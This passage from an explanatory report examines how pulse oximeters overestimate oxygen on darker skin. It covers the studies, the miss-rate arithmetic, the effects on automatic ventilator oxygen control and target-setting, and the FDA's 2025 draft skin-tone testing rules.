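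In the letter, Sjoding and colleagues measured occult hypoxaemia, which is low oxygen that the oximeter misses. They defined it as an SaO2 below 88% when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, a range that most staff would find reassuring. At Michigan, they found it in 88 of 749 such readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In the larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan results for age, sex and the state of the patient's heart and circulation barely changed them.

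Other hospital records show similar gaps. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* covers patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. A doctor there might check an oximeter once against a blood test to allow for its error. If the two results agreed, later normal readings were fairly reassuring for White patients but less so for Black patients, because the error varied more between readings in Black patients.

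This kind of study is open to several objections. The records contain race but not skin tone, which probably makes any optical gap look smaller, as explained earlier. A patient's oxygen can also change in the minutes between the two measurements, which adds random error for everyone but creates a racial gap only if the delay or the patients' stability differs between groups. In the study of children, the median delay was four minutes in both groups, so delay alone is an unlikely explanation. Most hospital databases also don't record which oximeter produced a reading. If Black patients more often attended hospitals with poor devices, part of the gap would come from the equipment.

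The letter's 11.7% is also hard to interpret because it is the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, which depends partly on how ill the patients are. A miss rate would instead be the share of patients with low oxygen whose readings were reassuring. Suppose an oximeter misses one in five cases of low oxygen in two groups of 1,000 patients and gives no false alarms. If 100 patients in the first group have low oxygen, it misses 20 of them, and 2.2% of its reassuring readings are wrong. With 200 such patients in the second group, it misses 40, and 4.8% are wrong. The second percentage is more than twice the first even though the oximeter works equally well in both groups.

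This could explain some of the gap in the letter, but probably not all of it. Sjoding and colleagues also scored how well the readings separated patients with low oxygen from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This score does not depend on how common low oxygen is, and it was lower for Black patients (0.84) than for White patients (0.89).

### What the pooled studies support

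The largest systematic review, by Martin and colleagues, covers 44 studies and more than 730,000 pairs of measurements. They rated 28 of the studies (64%) at high risk of bias. Thirty of the 44 studies found that oximeters were more likely to read too high in people with darker skin or from ethnic groups presumed to have it. But only about 1% of the participants had their skin tone assessed. The studies also used at least five definitions of occult hypoxaemia and allowed gaps of up to 30 minutes between paired measurements. Martin and colleagues judged the results too different to combine into one estimate.

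The results also depended on the type of study. Of the 18 studies that used existing hospital records, 17 found a gap. Of the 18 that recruited patients and took measurements for the study, half found none, but many of these could hardly have detected one. Pilcher and colleagues (2020) tested 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, only one of whom had dark skin. Bothma and colleagues (1996) measured skin colour with an instrument in 100 critically ill patients, but all of them had dark skin and most had saturations above 95%, where the error is smallest. Adler and colleagues (1998) found no difference in average error among 295 emergency patients, but the signal was unstable in 32% of those with dark skin and 11% of those with light skin.

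*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi, Goodall and colleagues, 2022) pooled eight studies that reported results for people with dark skin and found that oximeters overestimated their oxygen saturation by an average of 1.11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.29 to 1.93. For people with light skin, oximeters underestimated it by an average of 0.35 points, with an interval that included zero.

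The estimate for dark skin is based on only 221 people. When Shi and colleagues left out the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell slightly to 0.87 points, and the interval widened to between −0.46 and 2.19. The remaining studies therefore still show an average error in the same direction, but there are too few of them to rule out an average error of zero.

In *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024) pooled 23 studies with nearly 60,000 participants. Oximeters overestimated oxygen by an average of 1.27 points for dark skin and 0.70 for light skin, a smaller difference than in the earlier analysis. Singh and colleagues sorted people into skin tone groups partly by race, which may have made the difference look smaller. They suggest that the overestimates may not matter clinically, because the average errors were well below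 four points. But the average error is a poor measure of how often an oximeter misses low oxygen, which depends on how close patients are to the treatment threshold.

### How one point becomes many misses

Suppose a hospital gives oxygen to patients whose reading is 92% or lower, and a patient's true saturation is 90%. The oximeter misses this patient if it reads more than two points too high. In Shi and colleagues' pooled figures, the average error for dark skin is +1.11 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.52 points. For light skin, the average is −0.35 points, with a standard deviation of 1.49. If the errors follow a bell curve, the oximeter would miss about 28% of such patients with dark skin and about 6% of those with light skin.

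| True saturation | Chance of a reading above 92%, light skin | Chance of a reading above 92%, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 18% | 53% |
| 90% | 6% | 28% |
| 89% | 1% | 11% |
| 88% | 0.2% | 3% |

At a true saturation of 90%, the oximeter misses low oxygen almost five times as often in dark-skinned patients as in light-skinned patients, although the average errors differ by only about 1.5 points. That difference shifts the whole range of readings upwards, and many readings are close enough to the threshold that the shift carries them over it. The gap at lower saturations is probably wider than the table shows, because the overestimate on dark skin grows as oxygen falls.

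The same shift reduces false alarms for patients with dark skin. If a patient's true saturation is 94%, the chance that the oximeter reads 92% or lower is about 13% for light skin and 2% for dark skin. Light-skinned patients are therefore more likely to receive oxygen they don't need.

The chance of a miss also depends on the spread of the errors. If a device halved the spread on dark skin without changing the average error, the chance of a miss at 90% would fall from 28% to 12%. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, also model the risk of occult hypoxaemia from the average and spread of the errors, using published values for Black and White patients. They propose single-wavelength light sources as a remedy.

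A hospital could instead raise its threshold for everyone. Treating at 94% or lower would catch nearly all the dark-skinned patients in the table, because a patient with a true saturation of 90% would be missed only if the oximeter read more than four points too high. But the hospital would also give oxygen to many more people who do not need it, most of them light-skinned.

### Studies that measured skin tone

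Newer studies avoid many of the problems in hospital records by measuring skin tone with an instrument and taking the blood sample at nearly the same time as the reading. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory study of 34 healthy volunteers at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers lowered the volunteers' blood oxygen in steps to as little as 70% and measured their skin tone at nine places on the body. Nine of the 11 devices performed worse in the group with the darkest skin than in the group with the lightest.

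The size of the gap depended heavily on the device. At saturations between 70% and 80%, the Masimo MightySat read 0.3 points too high on average in the lightest third of volunteers and 4.0 points too high in the darkest third. The Nonin Onyx Vantage 9590 read 0.5 and 2.0 points too high. The cheaper Zacurate 500C was nearly correct in the lightest third but read 3.6 points too low in the darkest, with very large errors in both directions. Each third contained only about 11 people, so the figures for any single device are uncertain. But they show why a study that mixes unnamed devices can find a large gap, a small one or none.

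Leeb and colleagues also compared the instrument with the common practice of judging Fitzpatrick type from someone's face. Observers often classed volunteers as dark-skinned when the instrument did not. A manufacturer could therefore appear to have tested enough dark-skinned people without having done so.

Many patients don't have the warm hands and strong pulse of healthy volunteers. When circulation is poor, less blood reaches the finger and the pulsing part of the signal shrinks. Even in good conditions, that part makes up only 2% to 5% of the light absorbed, according to Al-Halawani and colleagues. Low blood pressure, cold and drugs that narrow the blood vessels can weaken it further.

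EquiOx, a study at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, tested pulse oximeters on 631 intensive care patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises the results. The typical reading was 1.7 percentage points too low. After adjustment, readings were 0.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, so on average they were closer to the true value on dark skin.

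About a fifth of the oximeter readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin. In the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025), Carolyn Hendrickson, who presented the study, called this the worrying direction of error because dangerously low oxygen may go undetected. She added that readings were much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers on whom manufacturers test the devices. Only 14% of the patients, or about 88 people, had dark skin, and Hendrickson called for larger studies with more such patients and more low oxygen saturations.

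The best evidence so far comes from the UK's EXAKT study. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service (NHS) in England had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. The tests ran from June 2022 to August 2024 and included 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, with people with dark skin deliberately overrepresented. Staff put two of the devices on a patient's fingers, recorded the readings and immediately took arterial blood, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. The study measured skin tone as the individual typology angle (ITA), using a spectrophotometer pressed to the back of the hand.

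At the same true saturation, all five devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical dark-skinned patient (an ITA of −44°) than for a typical light-skinned one (46°). The devices also tended to read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so their readings on dark skin were more accurate than on light skin at high saturations but less accurate at low ones.

That small shift had a large effect on misses. The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. To calculate the miss rate, Martin and colleagues counted how often the reading was above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower. On the worst device, the miss rate was 62% for dark skin and 27% for light skin. Across the five devices, the miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin.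 False alarms became less common as skin got darker, as in the worked example above. The overall accuracy score that device standards rely on did not vary consistently with skin tone.

EXAKT avoids most of the objections to earlier work, but it has limits. The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the gap larger than it would be for someone at home with a mild infection. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower, so the estimates for severe cases are imprecise. EXAKT also tested only cheap home oximeters. Hospital models may do better, although Fawzy and colleagues (2024) tested one on 12 intensive care patients and found that it considerably overestimated oxygen saturation in the five with dark skin. The laser pilot study describes a larger study of 320 children having heart procedures, in which LED oximeters from two manufacturers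 also made larger errors on darker skin.

Some recent results conflict with these findings. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* used measured skin colour in one hospital's records and found no clinically significant difference in accuracy. But 90% of its measurements came from patients at the lighter end of the scale, and all were made with one advanced type of oximeter.

Masimo, a large manufacturer, has announced that a study of its oximeters in 50 intensive care patients found no occult hypoxaemia (Shryock, 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*). With so few patients, the true rate could still be up to about 6%. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* reports the company's laboratory data, but these come from healthy volunteers without the anaemia or poor circulation of many hospital patients. Good devices may well have a small gap, but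 showing which ones do would take independent trials with many dark-skinned patients at low saturations.

### Late or missing treatment

An oximeter's error can harm patients only if it changes their care. This can happen in many cases, because the reading is often the only measurement of a patient's oxygen. Putcha and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 1.1% of emergency patients with chronic lung disease had an arterial blood test. In the US, the public insurer Medicare pays for oxygen at home when saturation is low enough, and it accepts an oximeter reading as proof, so a patient whose reading is two points too high could be refused.

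The error can also delay treatment. Suppose a patient's saturation is falling by one point every two hours and staff will start oxygen when the reading reaches 92%. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high, they will start three hours late.

Several studies have looked for such delays. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) studied hospital patients with COVID-19, including 1,216 who had both an oximeter reading and a blood test, and linked overestimated readings to later recognition that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment. Singh and colleagues cite this study and seven others on the consequences of overestimated readings, which include late or missing oxygen and drug treatment, readmission and death. Crooks and colleagues (2022) examined COVID-19 patients as they moved to intensive care. According to a summary by Narayana Swamy and colleagues, non-White patients had similar oximeter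 readings to White patients but lower blood oxygen. This would be expected if staff had relied on the readings and moved the non-White patients later in their illness.

Occult hypoxaemia is also associated with a higher risk of death. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a review, reports that Henry and colleagues found surgical patients with the condition had almost three times the odds of dying in hospital. The confidence interval was 1.2 to 7.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

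None of this proves that the oximeters caused the deaths. Patients with failing circulation are more likely both to die and to get a wrong reading, so deaths and wrong readings would be correlated even if staff had treated everyone perfectly. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies first counted occult hypoxaemia by race and then separately compared outcomes for patients with and without it, which tests the link between race, occult hypoxaemia and outcomes only indirectly. The review also found suggestive evidence that Black patients with undetected low oxygen receive worse treatment than White patients with the same problem, but too little for a firm conclusion.

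Treatment is still likely to be delayed wherever staff follow a fixed threshold. Staff can correct for a misleading reading if the patient is visibly struggling to breathe or if earlier readings show a steady decline. But some COVID-19 patients had very low oxygen without feeling or looking unwell, so the oximeter could be their only warning. Ventilators that automatically adjust oxygen based on the reading don't take the patient's appearance into account.

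## Ventilators that set oxygen from the oximeter reading

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, and staff can enrich that air with oxygen. Usually a nurse or therapist checks the oximeter and sets the amount of oxygen by hand. Some ventilators now adjust it automatically from the SpO2 reading, which is called closed-loop control. These controllers keep the reading closer to its target than busy staff do. But if the oximeter reads too high, the controller gives too little oxygen. No published trial has measured how often this happens in patients with dark skin.

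### A target, a rule and an alarm

*Automated control of inspired oxygen fraction in mechanically ventilated patients* (Eimer, Selpien and colleagues, 2025) describes one such controller, LeoClac, and a plan to test it on 40 adults in a German hospital. Staff choose a target band for the SpO2, which is 93% to 96% in this trial. An oximeter connected directly to the ventilator supplies the reading. If the reading falls below the band, the controller raises the inspired oxygen, the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes (21% in ordinary air). If the reading rises above the band, the controller lowers the inspired oxygen.

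LeoClac waits at least 45 seconds between oxygen increases and two minutes between reductions. Without these pauses, it would act again before the last change had reached the blood in the finger, and the oxygen level would swing up and down.

Staff also set an alarm limit for the inspired oxygen. If the controller exceeds the limit, the alarm sounds, but the controller keeps adjusting the oxygen until someone switches it off. The alarm is important because a controller can hide that a patient is getting worse, a concern raised in *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*. As the lungs fail, the controller adds more oxygen and the reading stays normal. An oximeter that reads too high would delay the alarm, because the controller would need less oxygen to keep the reading in the band.

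### Steadier readings in babies and adults

Much of the research on these controllers has been in premature babies, who often breathe irregularly and need frequent changes to their oxygen. Too little oxygen starves their organs, while too much damages the lungs and can detach the retina and cause blindness, according to LMU University Hospital Munich (2026). Yet *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites studies in which babies' readings were in the target range only 16% to 64% of the time. It also cites a meta-analysis of 13 trials with 343 patients, in which automatic control kept readings in range more of the time than manual control did.

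Controllers work well in adults too. *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients* found that patients receiving a fast flow of oxygen through the nose spent 96.5% of the time in the target range under automatic control and 89% under manual control. The SAVE-O2 AI trial tested a controller on 300 adults receiving extra oxygen through a nasal tube or mask in four US hospitals. Critical Care Reviews, which appraised the trial in August 2026, reports that readings were between 90% and 96% for 85% of the time with the controller and 63% without it. Most of the gain came from cutting excess oxygen, with time above 96% falling from 29% to 9%. Time below 88% fell from 3.6% to 2.0%.

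Steadier readings have not yet been shown to improve babies' health. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 1,082 extremely premature babies in 32 intensive care units. With automatic control, 39% died or developed serious bowel, lung or eye disease, compared with 41% under manual control, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial stopped early because too few babies joined, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It found no evidence that the controllers caused harm. Four serious software incidents occurred, but none appeared to hurt a baby.

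### An error that feedback cannot correct

If an oximeter overestimates a patient's oxygen by a fixed number of points, then

SpO2 = SaO2 + overestimate

The controller changes the oxygen until the SpO2 matches the target, so the true saturation settles at

SaO2 = target − overestimate

If the target is 92%, an oximeter that reads 1 point too high leaves the patient at 91%, and one that reads 4 points too high leaves them at 88%. The screen shows 92% in both cases. A faster or more advanced controller would not help, because it responds to the difference between the reading and the target, and that difference is zero. Correcting the error requires information from outside the control loop, such as a blood sample.

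The 1-point example is close to the skin tone gap that Martin and colleagues measured in the EXAKT study. If a controller used the study's oximeters to hold a light-skinned and a dark-skinned patient at the same target, the dark-skinned patient's true saturation would be about 0.6 to 1.5 points lower.

Errors of 4 points also occur, but skin tone probably accounts for only part of them. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* cites a study of COVID-19 patients by Crooks and colleagues, in which oximeters overestimated true saturations of 85% to 89% by an average of 3.9 points in Black patients, 5.8 in Asian patients and 2.4 in White patients. More than half of the average error in Black patients therefore also appeared in White patients. These averages may exaggerate the lasting error, because selecting blood samples with low oxygen also selects moments when a patient's oxygen had briefly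 dipped.

In some patients, oximeters read too low. *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* (Abella, 2025) reports that, after adjustment, readings in EquiOx, the study of intensive care patients in San Francisco, averaged 1.6 points too low on dark skin and 2.2 points too low on light skin. With a target of 92%, a controller would hold the average dark-skinned patient at a true saturation of 93.6% and the average light-skinned patient at 94.2%. Neither would be short of oxygen, and the light-skinned patient would be further from the target. The harm from a controller therefore depends on the oximeter and the patients, as well as on their skin tone.

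### CLOUDIMPP and the missing skin tones

*Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)* (Atakul, Ceylan and colleagues, 2024) tested a controller on 33 children on ventilators at four hospitals in Turkey. Half the children were under 18 months old. In this crossover trial, each child had two hours of automatic control and two hours of manual control, in random order with a 30-minute gap, so that each child could be compared with themselves rather than with other children. Doctors chose a target oxygen saturation band for each child, ranging from 88–92% to 94–98%, and used the same band in both periods.

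Children typically spent 95.7% of the time in the band under automatic control and 65.6% under manual control. The controller also used about half as much oxygen, and most children needed no manual adjustments while it was on. The time with readings below 88% did not differ significantly between the two. Some of the trial's authors work for Hamilton Medical, which makes the ventilators.

The main result shows how well the controller held the oximeter's reading, which came from the controller's own sensor. If the sensor had read 4 points too high throughout, the result could still have been 95.7%. Measuring that error would have required arterial blood samples during both periods.

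Atakul and colleagues included no children with skin darker than type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, so the trial has no data on the two darkest types. They acknowledge this as a limitation, but their exclusion criteria do not mention skin. It is unclear whether the hospitals turned darker-skinned children away or had none to include. Atakul and colleagues add that targets may need adjusting for pigment even within the range they studied. Hamilton Medical cites the trial on its product page to support its statement that the controller keeps patients in a safe SpO2 range, but a reading in that range indicates a safe oxygen saturation only if the oximeter is accurate.

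SAVE-O2 AI included more people with dark skin. Douin reports in *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* that 65 of the 300 patients had dark skin and 168 had medium skin on the Monk scale. Each patient wore the controller's oximeter and a separate hospital oximeter, usually on opposite hands. Automatic control increased the time in range by 28 percentage points according to the controller's oximeter, but by only 14 points according to the hospital's. Some of this difference is expected, because the controller corrects for every change in its oximeter's reading, including changes caused by sensor errors.

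The improvement was similar across skin tones, which Critical Care Reviews calls reassuring. But it notes that the groups were small and that the trial did not check the readings against arterial blood. A second oximeter cannot replace the blood test, because both may read too high on the same dark-skinned patient.

The trial also recorded one case in which a poor oximeter signal led the controller to raise a sleeping patient's oxygen flow to 15 litres a minute, the most it could deliver. The patient then had a nosebleed. Software can check for a weak or noisy signal like this one, but a strong, steady signal that gives a reading 2 points too high would pass the check.

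Other research on automatic oxygen systems provides little evidence about skin tone. *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, a review of systems for long-term oxygen therapy, found that all eight of its studies reported limited demographic information. Eimer and colleagues will count blood samples with low oxygen, which could reveal oximeter errors, but they plan no analysis by skin tone.

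There appear to be no published simulations of a controller fed readings biased by skin tone, and no trials comparing the true saturation of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients under automatic control. The case for a gap therefore rests on well-documented oximeter errors and the arithmetic of feedback. These make a gap very likely wherever the oximeter reads higher on dark skin, but they do not show how many patients it harms.

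### Manual control and the same reading

Switching off the controller would not remove the error, because nurses use the same readings. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses two large databases of hospital records to estimate how racial differences in oximeter error affect doctors' ventilation decisions. The effect was more pronounced on how long patients stayed on a ventilator, and its size differed between the databases.

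Manual control may still protect some patients by accident. Atakul and colleagues note that staff worry more about low oxygen than high oxygen and tend to leave readings above the target. In their trial, readings were slightly too high for 14.2% of the time under manual control and 0.3% under automatic control. If a child's oximeter reads 3 points too high, a reading 3 points above the target means the true saturation is on target. A precise controller removes that margin, but it also shortens the dips that staff miss between checks, so it is unknown whether dark-skinned patients do better or worse under automatic control. Going back to manual control would make light-skinned patients' oxygen less steady and expose them to more excess oxygen.

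### Blood tests that set a personal target

A blood test can show how far a patient's oximeter is off. *Optimization of Inspired Oxygen during Mechanical Ventilation (OPTI-OXYGEN)*, by Pannu, Peters and colleagues, describes a trial at Ohio State University that uses one arterial sample, taken within 24 hours of the patient going on a ventilator, to choose the target for the oximeter reading. If the oximeter reads 3 to 5 points too high, the target is 93% to 97%. If it reads up to 2 points too high or up to 5 points too low, the target is 90% to 94%. If the error is larger, doctors choose the target themselves. Software then alerts a therapist when the oxygen needs changing, but a closed-loop controller could use the same targets.

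This method adjusts for each patient's oximeter error, so it needs no skin tone categories and also helps light-skinned patients whose oximeters read too high. The correction is rough. A patient whose oximeter reads 4 points too high would have a true saturation of 89% to 93%, while one whose oximeter reads 2 points too high would have 88% to 92%. If the oximeter read 5 points too low, the true saturation would be 95% to 99%, and Pannu and colleagues accept some hidden excess oxygen in such cases. They also note that the error can change during a hospital stay, but later blood tests do not change the target in their trial.

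For light-skinned patients, the main drawback is an invasive test that often changes nothing. Many ventilated adults have arterial blood tests anyway, but repeated sampling is harder in small children. Eimer and colleagues call for a blood test only when staff are unsure which of two oximeters to trust. If both read too high by the same amount, staff would have no reason under this rule to order the test.

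### The price of a higher target

Hospitals could instead raise the target. Al-Halawani and colleagues cite a study by Jubran and Tobin in which an SpO2 target of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95%. A controller could apply either target, but a hospital would have to decide whether to use the higher one for everyone or only for people with dark skin.

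The table below shows the estimated effect of each target, based on the average errors and spreads that Shi and colleagues pooled. The estimates assume that errors follow a bell curve, each patient's error stays constant and the controller holds the reading exactly at the target.

| Reading held at | Skin | Average true saturation | Patients below 90% | Patients above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Light | 92.4% | 6% | 4% |
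| 92% | Dark | 90.9% | 28% | 0.3% |
| 95% | Light | 95.4% | Under 0.1% | 59% |
| 95% | Dark | 93.9% | 0.5% | 23% |

A target of 95% for everyone nearly eliminates low oxygen in both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, but it puts more than half of the light-skinned patients above 95%. Raising the target only for dark-skinned patients avoids that, but about a quarter of them would then be above 95%, and staff would have to classify skin tone at the bedside.

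No single correction suits every patient in a group. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeter errors in hospital records were higher on average in Black patients and also varied more. If they vary more than the table assumes, more dark-skinned patients would have oxygen levels that are too low or too high at either target. A researcher at Vanderbilt Health considered setting a higher target for patients with more pigmented skin, but cautioned that oximeters might be less accurate for them in both directions.

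For most adults, the extra oxygen may do little harm. Critical Care Reviews cites three large trials in ventilated adults in which giving less oxygen did not reduce deaths, but Eimer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that linked generous oxygen therapy to higher mortality. The risk of modestly raising an adult's target seems worth taking to prevent low oxygen, but a higher target would use more oxygen, which matters where supplies are short.

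Premature babies have much less room for error. *Apnea of Prematurity and Oxidative Stress* explains that higher oxygen levels may improve their survival but cause more eye and lung disease, while lower levels may increase deaths and bowel disease. It favours an SpO2 range of 90–95% over one below 89%. Raising the 90–95% range by 3 points for every baby, to 93–98%, would put light-skinned babies with accurate oximeters at greater risk of eye damage without benefiting them.

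Even the size of the correction is uncertain in babies, because researchers chose the recommended band using oximeter readings rather than blood samples. The band therefore already allows for the typical error in the babies they studied. A dark-skinned baby would need a correction only for the difference between their own error and the typical one. Adding the full overestimate to the target would give the baby too much oxygen.

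## The US regulator's proposed skin tone tests for oximeters

Hospitals would have less need to adjust oxygen targets if manufacturers found and fixed the skin tone gap before selling an oximeter. In the US, manufacturers test their own devices and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the devices can be sold for medical use. Under the FDA's current advice, from 2013, manufacturers can test as few as two volunteers with dark skin. A January 2025 draft would raise that minimum to 38 and limit the gap between skin tones, but the FDA had still not finalized it as of October 2026.

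### Lowering volunteers' oxygen in the laboratory

The main test is a controlled desaturation study, which resembles the experiment that manufacturers use to calibrate an oximeter. Researchers put a thin tube into a healthy volunteer's artery to take repeated blood samples, and fit the oximeter to a finger. The volunteer breathes a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, and the researchers reduce the oxygen in steps until the volunteer's saturation falls from nearly 100% to about 70%.

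At each step, the researchers wait for the saturation to settle, because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the finger. They then draw blood and record the oximeter's reading at the same moment. The error for that pair is the oximeter's reading (SpO2) minus the sample's oxygen saturation (SaO2). Unlike hospital records, the study includes many very low saturations.

### How a single accuracy figure hides a gap

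Manufacturers summarise these errors in one number, the accuracy root mean square, or Arms:

Arms = √[sum of (SpO2 − SaO2)² ÷ number of pairs]

A lower Arms is better. Recently cleared oximeters typically have an Arms of 2% to 3%, according to a 2023 FDA discussion paper. At 3%, about two-thirds of readings are within 3 percentage points of the blood test and about 95% are within 6.

Arms combines the average error with the spread of the errors:

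Arms² = (average error)² + (standard deviation)²

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommends an Arms of no more than 3% for ordinary finger clips, tested on at least 10 healthy volunteers with at least 200 pairs of measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the total if that is larger, should be "darkly pigmented", but the guidance doesn't include a scale for deciding who qualifies.

The table shows a hypothetical study that meets this minimum, with 20 pairs from each volunteer. The oximeter is right on average for the eight lighter-skinned volunteers and reads 4 points too high for the two dark-skinned ones.

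| Volunteers | Pairs | Average error | Standard deviation | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with lighter skin | 160 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 with dark skin | 40 | +4.0 | 1.5 | 4.3% |
| All 10 | 200 | +0.8 | 2.2 | 2.3% |

The oximeter comfortably meets the 3% limit, but it would fail if the manufacturer tested it only on the dark-skinned volunteers. With the same spread, it could read 5.8 points too high on dark skin and still just pass. Recruiting more dark-skinned people, so that they made up a quarter of the volunteers, would lower that figure only to 5.2 points.

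Calculating Arms separately for each group would catch this device but not every biased one, because squaring the errors makes readings that are too high count the same as readings that are too low. Suppose an oximeter reads 1.5 points too low on light skin and 1.5 points too high on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Its Arms is 2.1% for each group. But if a patient's true saturation is 90%, the chance of a reassuring reading above 92% is about 1% for light skin and 37% for dark skin. This helps explain why miss rates in the EXAKT study rose sharply with darker skin while the overall accuracy score showed no consistent pattern.

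### How manufacturers followed the 2013 advice

The public documents seldom show whether manufacturers tested dark-skinned volunteers. In a Johns Hopkins-led study reported by Sleep Review, researchers searched the FDA's clearance summaries from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance.

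Sleep Review takes this to mean that most manufacturers ignored the advice. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a manufacturer could have tested two dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning them in the summary. However, a hospital comparing products could not have known whether a manufacturer had done so.

The usual route to market, a process called 510(k), also does little to expose a skin tone gap. A manufacturer has to show that its new oximeter is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the older device reads too high on dark skin and nobody has measured the error, a new one with the same fault can look equivalent.

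### Who would take part in the new test

The FDA published its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* on 7 January 2025, after four years of warnings and consultation. In 2022, a panel of outside advisers told the agency that oximeters performed differently on patients with dark skin and put them at greater risk. The panel wanted a standard way to assess skin tone and a stricter Arms limit.

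The table compares the main tests in the two documents.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of measurements | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2 or 15%, whichever is larger | At least 25% |
| Method of judging skin tone | None named | Monk scale and ITA |
| Arms limit for finger clips | 3% or less | Below 3%, allowing for sampling error |
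| Limit on the gap between skin tones | None | 1.5 or 3.5 points, depending on saturation |

Researchers would first match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk scale and place the person in one of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 or 8–10. Each group would need at least a quarter of the volunteers, or 38 people in a study of 150. Men and women would each have to make up at least 40% of every group.

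The researchers would also measure the forehead with an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA). At least half of the darkest group should have an ITA of −50° or lower, which is darker than the typical dark-skinned patient in EXAKT (−44°). This would prevent a manufacturer from filling the group with people whose skin is barely dark enough to qualify.

The draft recommends a separate ITA measurement where the sensor's light enters the skin. For a finger clip, this is the back of the fingertip just below the nail, which can differ in colour from the forehead.

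Other recommendations make it harder to produce a flattering result. The manufacturer should not test the device on people whose readings it used for calibration. The analysis should account for everyone who enrolled and every pair of measurements, including missing or invalid ones. Otherwise, a manufacturer could leave out readings with weak signals, which are more common on dark skin.

### How large a gap the draft allows

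Under the draft, the difference in average error between groups must be below 3.5 percentage points at true saturations from 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points at true saturations above 85%. The manufacturer compares every pair of Monk groups and applies the limits to the largest difference.

It then repeats the test with ITA at the sensor site, estimating how much the average error changes over 100 degrees, roughly the difference between light skin at 50° and dark skin at −50°. The same two limits apply. Because ITA is a continuous measure, this test avoids treating people with Monk shades 7 and 8 as wholly different.

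Some oximeters already on sale would probably meet the 3.5-point limit, and others would probably fail it. In the laboratory study by Leeb and colleagues, at saturations of 70% to 80%, the average error differed between the lightest and darkest thirds of volunteers by 3.7 points for the Masimo MightySat and 1.5 points for the Nonin Onyx Vantage 9590. Neither result predicts with certainty whether a device would pass, because those thirds do not match the Monk groups and the draft's range extends up to 85%, where errors tend to be smaller.

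The 1.5-point limit matters more for most patients, because doctors usually make decisions about oxygen at saturations above 85%. EXAKT found gaps in five home oximeters that work out to about 0.7 to 1.7 points over 100 degrees of ITA. Some of these oximeters might therefore pass, although all five missed low oxygen more than twice as often on dark skin as on light skin.

The draft is stricter than the limit alone, because the upper end of the gap's 95% confidence interval also has to be below it. If sampling error adds 0.5 points, the measured gap has to be below 1.0. A device with a gap of 0.9 points could then still pass. If that device is right on average for light skin, reads 0.9 points too high on average for dark skin, and has errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would miss many more dark-skinned patients. With a treatment threshold of 92%, it would miss about 9% of light-skinned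 patients and 23% of dark-skinned ones whose true saturation is 90%.

The FDA's proposed limits would remove the worst oximeters but would not make missed cases of low oxygen equally common across skin tones. Limiting the difference in miss rates would address that harm more directly, but the result would depend on which treatment threshold the FDA chose. Hospitals use different thresholds, which is a reasonable argument for limiting the average error instead.

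### Labels and a public list

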